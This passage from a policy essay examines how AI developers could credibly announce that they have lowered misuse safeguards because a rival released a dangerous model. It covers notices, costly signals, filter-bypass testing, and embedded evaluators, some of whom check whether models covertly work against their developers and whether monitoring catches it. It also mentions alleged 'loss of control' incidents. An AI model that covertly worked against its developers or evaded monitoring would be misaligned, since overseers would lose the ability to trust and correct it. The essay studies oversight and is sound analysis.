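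A company can also delay telling anyone. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. A breach ought to be easier to report than weaker safeguards, because it involves a particular system and an obvious government to tell, and that government may be able to limit the damage if it hears quickly. A change to a misuse filter has no identifiable victim, and the company may still be arguing internally about how much it matters. A developer that is slow to report a breach is unlikely to be faster to admit that it weakened a safeguard, which is more awkward and less definite.

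One case can't show how developers usually behave, and some delay can be reasonable. A company that reports an incident before it understands what happened could mislead officials. But officials who learn of a breach late lose the chance to decide for themselves how urgent it is.

The existing rules also allow long delays, from 30 days under the state laws to six months for Anthropic's Risk Reports. Suppose a rival releases a dangerous open-weight model on 1 June. A careful developer takes three weeks to confirm the danger, lowers its safeguards on 22 June and publishes its reasons 30 days later, on 22 July. If Congress then spends 85 days on the subject, there may still be no law on 15 October. By then, attackers could have been running copies of the rival's model for four and a half months.

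Even a late alarm could help. A law passed too late to cover one model might still require safeguards for the next, and officials who have received one serious warning may respond faster to a second. The case for acknowledgment is stronger if the danger grows over several generations of models than if the first reckless release could cause a catastrophe.

### Telling the public or telling officials

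A developer could also warn a government confidentially. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected to publish summaries of its evaluations when it deployed a model. If it kept training a model or gave only a few people access, it would probably share the details with a US government body instead. California's law already requires some confidential reporting of this kind.

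The main advantage of a confidential notice is that it can include more detail. If a developer publicly names a rival whose model gives dangerous biological advice, it also tells attackers which model to use. It can avoid this by being vague, but a vague statement gives officials little reason to change their minds. In private, the developer could name the model, hand over test results and explain how attackers might get around the remaining protections. It might also alert officials sooner, because it would not have to worry about headlines or its share price.

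Officials can ignore a confidential warning without anyone else finding out. They may also want the dangerous capability for their own military or intelligence agencies. If the president opposes regulation, an official who privately learns of a danger may have little power to respond and good reason not to make trouble. Casar and Ansari could react to the essays by Amodei and Wang because the essays were public. Foreign governments, journalists and other developers also would not see a private notice to Washington, although a dangerous model could harm people in any country.

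Confidential warnings also require a recipient with the expertise to check them. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Budget is an imperfect measure of competence, but a small office might struggle to evaluate a company's claims about its rival quickly, particularly if it had to test both models.

In Britain, Prime Minister Burnham spoke privately with developers, a specialist institute gave its assessment, and Burnham made a public statement, all within a few days. He did not have to rely on the companies' word, and the public learned enough to ask what he planned to do. Nobody outside the private conversations knows what Amodei and Hassabis told him or whether it changed his view, but he publicly credited AISI's letter.

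### When officials hear a reason to race

A developer that uses a competitor clause tells officials that frontier AI is dangerous and that a rival has caught up. Officials who mainly fear a catastrophe may conclude that everyone should slow down, while those who mainly fear losing to China may conclude that American companies need fewer restrictions.

Suppose an official initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high and a 30% chance that China is close to overtaking the United States. After the announcement, those estimates rise to 33% and 80%. The official now takes the danger more seriously but may also be more eager to race, because their fear of losing has grown more than their concern about the risk.

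This concern is realistic, because Trump has cited the possibility that China could catch up as an argument for lighter rules. On 3 December he signed a law to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, which his administration expects to allow more data centres. He presented it as a way to compete with China, according to the Associated Press article *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law was not a response to Amodei's essay three days earlier, but it had the bipartisan support that new safety rules still needed.

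Developers may encourage this reaction when they mention China in their warnings. Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and asked Congress to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His argument is coherent, because a larger American lead would give companies more room to be careful. But politicians could pass the export controls, leave out the safety rules and use the larger lead to build faster.

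The danger of this outcome depends on who the rival is. If it is an American company, the US government could regulate both developers, and racing would make little sense as a response. If it is a Chinese company, officials would have to negotiate or compete, and the new dialogue makes negotiation somewhat easier. If the rival has released open weights, no law or treaty can recall the copies. OpenAI's clause doesn't require the company to name the rival, so officials might not know which situation they faced.

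## What would make an acknowledgment credible

A credible acknowledgment should be hard to fake and hard to omit. An official can't tell from a one-line acknowledgment whether the developer had a good reason for lowering its safeguards, so an acknowledgment should require enough that a developer without a sound case would struggle to write a convincing one. Outsiders should also be likely to notice if a developer owed an acknowledgment and didn't publish it. Otherwise, an official who sees none can't tell whether there was anything to announce.

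### What a notice should contain

The developer should publish the acknowledgment before the change takes effect. OpenAI's clause sets no deadline, so if someone discovered an unannounced weakening of a filter, OpenAI could reply that the acknowledgment is on its way. If the acknowledgment had to come first, the unannounced change would be a violation. Advance notice also gives outsiders time to spot a mistake, which matters most before a release of open weights, because the developer can't recall them.

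The notice should compare the old safeguard with the new one, using the same measurement for both. A phrase like "we have recalibrated our filters" could describe almost any change, but a developer that wanted to mislead people about a measured result would have to invent data, and its own engineers would know. Developers should already have the figures. OpenAI, for example, plans to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a level of effectiveness that it must reach. Some published descriptions are too vague to serve as a baseline. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it now monitors frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, which could remain true even if it cut that coverage substantially.

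The developer should estimate absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on an escape clause has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk, even when it adds a lot. The marginal estimate is easy to understate because it depends on a guess about how many attackers could use the rival's system instead. If the developer publishes both estimates, readers can see how much of its case rests on that guess.

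A credible acknowledgment should name the people who approved the change and any internal body that advised against it. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, so a notice that mentions only "our internal process" could hide a serious disagreement.

The exception should have an expiry date and conditions for restoring the safeguard. One condition is that the rival fixes or withdraws its system. Another is that the developer builds a more capable model, because attackers could then no longer use the rival's older system as a good substitute. This second condition is especially important if the rival has released open weights, which will still be available years later. An expiry date also makes a missing notice easier to spot, since anyone who finds the weaker safeguard still in use after that date can ask for the renewal notice.

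Most of these details do little to stop a developer from staying silent. To address this, the developer could publish a signed statement every three months that it has lowered no safeguards except those it has announced. An executive would then have to sign a false statement to hide a change, and that statement could bring legal penalties. Anthropic's Risk Reports come fairly close to this, because they must cover noteworthy changes in the company's protections.

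The notice also needs evidence about the rival and confirmation from someone outside the company, and these are much harder to provide.

### Why it helps to put something at stake

Research on costly signals examines why people believe some claims from speakers they don't trust. The usual answer is that the speaker has done something that would have been too expensive if the claim were false. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They distinguish four kinds of cost:

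- tying hands, or making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break;
- sunk costs, which the speaker pays at the start and can't recover;
- installment costs, which the speaker keeps paying over time, for example by submitting to regular verification;
- reducible costs, which the speaker pays at the start but can offset later, depending on how it behaves.

One of their case studies compares two companies' behaviour around the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI published a long document about the model's risks, while Anthropic had kept its chatbot Claude off the market until another company released a similar product. The CSET report treats Anthropic's delay as a costly signal of restraint, because the company gave up an early lead. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.)

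However, taking a loss doesn't by itself make a developer's competitor notice credible. Holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra was probably expensive for OpenAI, but that doesn't show whether a particular rival has weak filters. A developer has to lose more if its claim is false than if it is true. One way to arrange this is for the developer to promise in advance to accept an independent checker's verdict.

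Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 100 if the checker accepts its case. If the checker rejects it, the developer must restore its safeguards and keep the model off the market for a month, which leaves it 200 worse off. A developer with a sound case expects a 10% chance of rejection, and an opportunist expects 70%.

- Sound case: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70
- Opportunist: 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 200 = −110

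Only the developer with the sound case would go ahead. This result depends on the checker's accuracy. If both developers faced a 30% chance of rejection, each would expect to gain 10, and the promise would no longer show which one had the sound case.

### Proving that a rival's safeguards are weaker

OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's system is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards. An outsider can show more of this for some kinds of safeguard than for others.

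Refusals and filters are the easiest safeguards to test. A tester can send the same dangerous requests to both companies' products, spend the same number of hours trying to get around each set of filters, and compare how often each product gives useful help. Without equal effort, a developer could make its rival look careless by spending a month attacking the rival's filters and a day attacking its own. Repeated successful attacks show that a filter is weak, but a filter that withstands every attack in the test may still fail against others.

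A developer using the competitor clause needs to show that a rival lacks monitoring, and an outside test can rarely do that. If the rival closes a tester's account after a series of dangerous requests, the tester learns that the rival has monitoring. If nothing happens, the rival may have no monitoring, but it may also have recognised the tester or be gathering evidence before it acts.

Other safeguards are even less visible. OpenAI counts limiting access to trusted customers as a safeguard, but a tester might have to lie on an application to find out how carefully a rival checks its customers. Trying to steal a model's weights to test their security would be a crime. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that many risks also depend on procedures inside the company, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo, which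 tests models for deceptive behaviour, was explaining why outsiders need more than access to a finished model, but a competitor usually has only that. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its own commitments about competitors apply.

A developer that needs proof can get it much more easily from an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model, train it further to remove its refusals and test what it can do, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on an identical copy. The company that released the weights can't monitor those copies. At the other extreme, outsiders can't test an unreleased system at all.

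A careful developer would make a narrower claim than OpenAI's clause calls for. It might be able to show that its filters are harder to bypass than its rival's, but it usually couldn't show that its safeguards as a whole are more protective.

A developer with good evidence may not be able to publish all of it. A detailed account of how to defeat a filter would help attackers, and the tests may have broken the rival's terms of service. Even a true accusation would look self-serving, because the developer is telling customers that a competitor's product is dangerous. If the accusation is false, it could damage the rival's business and lead to a lawsuit.

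The developer could reduce some of these problems by showing its results to the rival first. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. An AI developer might reasonably allow less time. If the rival fixed its filters, the developer wouldn't need an exception, which would be better for the public than any notice. If the rival ignored the warning, the developer would have a stronger case for one. OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to contact the rival.

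The developer could publish the rival's name, the test method and the overall results, and give the dangerous details to an independent checker, who would state publicly whether they support the claim. Anthropic has adopted a similar arrangement for its own risk assessments. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives outsiders access and has them report their conclusions.

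### External reviewers

A useful reviewer needs access to the evidence, independence from the developer and the power to publish. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A marginal-risk argument doesn't trigger an outside review by itself, even when it means the board and the trust must both approve the report.

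Anthropic's rules on independence are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the trust must approve Anthropic's choice. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The timing of the external review is less satisfactory. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the board and the trust could approve a marginal-risk argument before any outsider has assessed it. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review first, but doesn't yet require this.

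A checker who can read the unredacted version of a report can assess the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But a developer can also withhold evidence without redacting anything, so someone checking a competitor notice would need the right to request the underlying data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that had no specific redactions to assess but relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

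### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one of the assessments.

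| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assessing risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope, and SecureBio needs approval to publish |
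| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Testing models and whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with limited access and publication rights |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Investigating whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR, at OpenAI | Looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and testing its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
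| Transluce, at OpenAI | Reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

None of OpenAI's four assignments, as described, includes checking whether the company has relaxed its misuse filters because of a rival. At Anthropic, SecureBio's task comes closest to this, but SecureBio has some of the weakest rights to publish. METR is much better placed to notice an unannounced change at Anthropic, if it looks for one.

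OpenAI's terms are also more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest people.

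Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo's paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential. The same right could be valuable when a developer gives notice that it lowered safeguards because of a competitor. If readers learned that OpenAI had declined to confirm when it changed a filter, they would have good reason to be suspicious.

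In both programmes, the company under review chooses the evaluator. Reuters reported earlier in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. Money can also compromise independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

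An evaluator inside one company normally sees only that company's safeguards. METR is an exception because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of them blamed the other in a notice, METR might already know enough to judge the claim, but its confidentiality duties to both would probably stop it from using that knowledge. The two companies could agree in advance to let METR answer a single question, such as whose biology filters are harder to get around. Such an agreement still wouldn't cover the most worrying rivals, since a company that releases dangerous models without safeguards is unlikely to invite METR to evaluate it.

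### Government institutes and employees

A government institute may be the best body to compare two developers, because it doesn't compete with either and can handle classified information about weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, AISI. However, a voluntary agreement depends on the developer's cooperation, and the rival may not have signed one. The institute's government may also prefer not to publish a finding that embarrasses a domestic company or strains relations with another country.

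Courts can sometimes force companies to disclose what they wouldn't share voluntarily. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a lawsuit can give the state access to internal records that would help test them. However, a lawsuit is a slow way to check a notice about a filter change due in two weeks.

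Employees have the best chance of spotting a false or missing acknowledgment. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its employees, and its policy bars non-disparagement agreements that would prevent staff from raising safety concerns. But access isn't much use if employees are afraid to speak. A few weeks before it announced its evaluators, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

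Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. If so, the people most likely to know about an unannounced change may not tell evaluators at OpenAI.

### One change announced in two ways

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, has adopted OpenAI's clause word for word. A rival called Rowan releases an open-weight model, Rowan‑3, that gives dangerous biological advice. Alder wants to make its own biology filter less sensitive, and publishes this notice:

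> We have adjusted the safeguards we require for biological and chemical capability under section 4.3 of our framework. We have confirmed that another developer released a system with High capability without comparable safeguards, and we judge that our adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Our safeguards remain more protective. In our tests, our filters blocked 85% of dangerous requests, compared with 10% for the other system.

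This notice arguably meets every disclosure condition in the clause, but a reader could verify almost nothing except that Alder published it. Nobody can test the rival's system because the notice doesn't identify it, and the notice doesn't show how well Alder's filter worked before. A full notice might contain the following.

| Item | What Alder publishes | What a reader could verify |
|---|---|---|
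| Timing | Notice on 1 June, change on 15 June | Whether the product began answering more borderline questions before 15 June |
| Safeguard | The filter will block 85% of 400 dangerous test requests, down from 98%. Monitoring stays the same | An embedded evaluator could rerun the test and inspect the monitoring. The public could not |
| Benefit to Alder | The filter will wrongly block 1% of legitimate biology questions, down from 5%, which should win back customers | Researchers who use the product could see whether it refuses fewer of their questions |
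| Rival | Rowan‑3 gave useful answers to 90% of the same requests. Rowan saw the results on 10 May and did not respond | A qualified laboratory could download the model and test it. Rowan could dispute the account |
| Risk | Of 100 groups seeking a weapon, Alder's model would help 6, up from 2. Total successes would rise from 15 to 16, or 19 at worst | The arithmetic. Experts could challenge the estimates |
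| Approvers | The chief executive and a named board committee. The safety group had recommended a smaller change | Employees would know if this was false, and journalists could ask the people named |
| Expiry | 1 December, or when Alder releases a more capable model | Whether Alder publishes a renewal or restores the filter |
| Confirmation | An embedded evaluator checked Alder's figures, and a government institute tested Rowan‑3 | Whether both bodies published statements, and who paid them |

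Both notices include the 85% figure. It looks reassuring in the short notice, but readers of the full one learn that 60 of the 400 dangerous requests will get through, compared with 8 before.

The risk estimate is still the weakest part of the full notice. Rowan‑3 already enables 15 groups to succeed, including the 2 that could get past Alder's old filter. Alder's weaker filter would let its model help 4 more groups, but Alder assumes that 3 of them could have used Rowan‑3 anyway, so it estimates that the total would rise only to 16. If none of the 4 could have used Rowan‑3, the total would rise to 19. The notice should include this worst case because an opportunist could choose the assumption that gives a lower total without falsifying any test results. A real developer would also find it much harder to produce numbers this precise.

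If Rowan‑3 were a closed model, readers could verify less. Rowan might change its filters the day after the notice appeared, so a laboratory that later found no problem couldn't tell whether Alder had been wrong or Rowan had fixed the problem. Alder would need a checker to repeat its tests before publication.

### Whether demanding notices encourage silence

A full notice would take weeks to prepare and give critics plenty of material. If a developer is unlikely to be caught staying silent, requiring more in each notice could lead to fewer notices, as happened with trade safeguards.

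This objection is weaker for a developer that has followed OpenAI's clause. The developer would already have tested the rival's system to "rigorously confirm" that it is dangerous and poorly protected. It would also know how its own filter had changed and who had approved the decision. The extra work would fall mainly on a developer that had skipped these steps. Such a developer is also the most likely to stay silent, so stricter notices need to come with better detection, such as regular signed statements and evaluators with a right to inspect safeguards.

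The amount of evidence a developer must provide should depend on how much the change weakens the safeguard, not on whether the developer blames a rival or gives another reason. If Alder needed a full notice to cite Rowan‑3 but only one line to announce a "technical improvement", it would call the change a technical improvement. The rules could, for example, require a full notice for any change that at least doubles the number of dangerous test requests getting through. The comparison should start from the last level that the developer justified in full. Otherwise, the developer could make a series of cuts that each stay below the limit.

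A developer that faces a real emergency could publish the basic facts before lowering its safeguards and the evidence about its rival within 30 days. If it didn't publish the evidence in time, the exception would lapse. This would make it easier for an honest developer to publish a notice on time, though an opportunist could still benefit from weaker safeguards for a month.

The objection remains strong for changes that even an embedded evaluator might miss, such as having fewer people review alerts. A developer risks little by hiding such a change, so a short notice it is willing to publish may be more useful than a full one it would avoid publishing.
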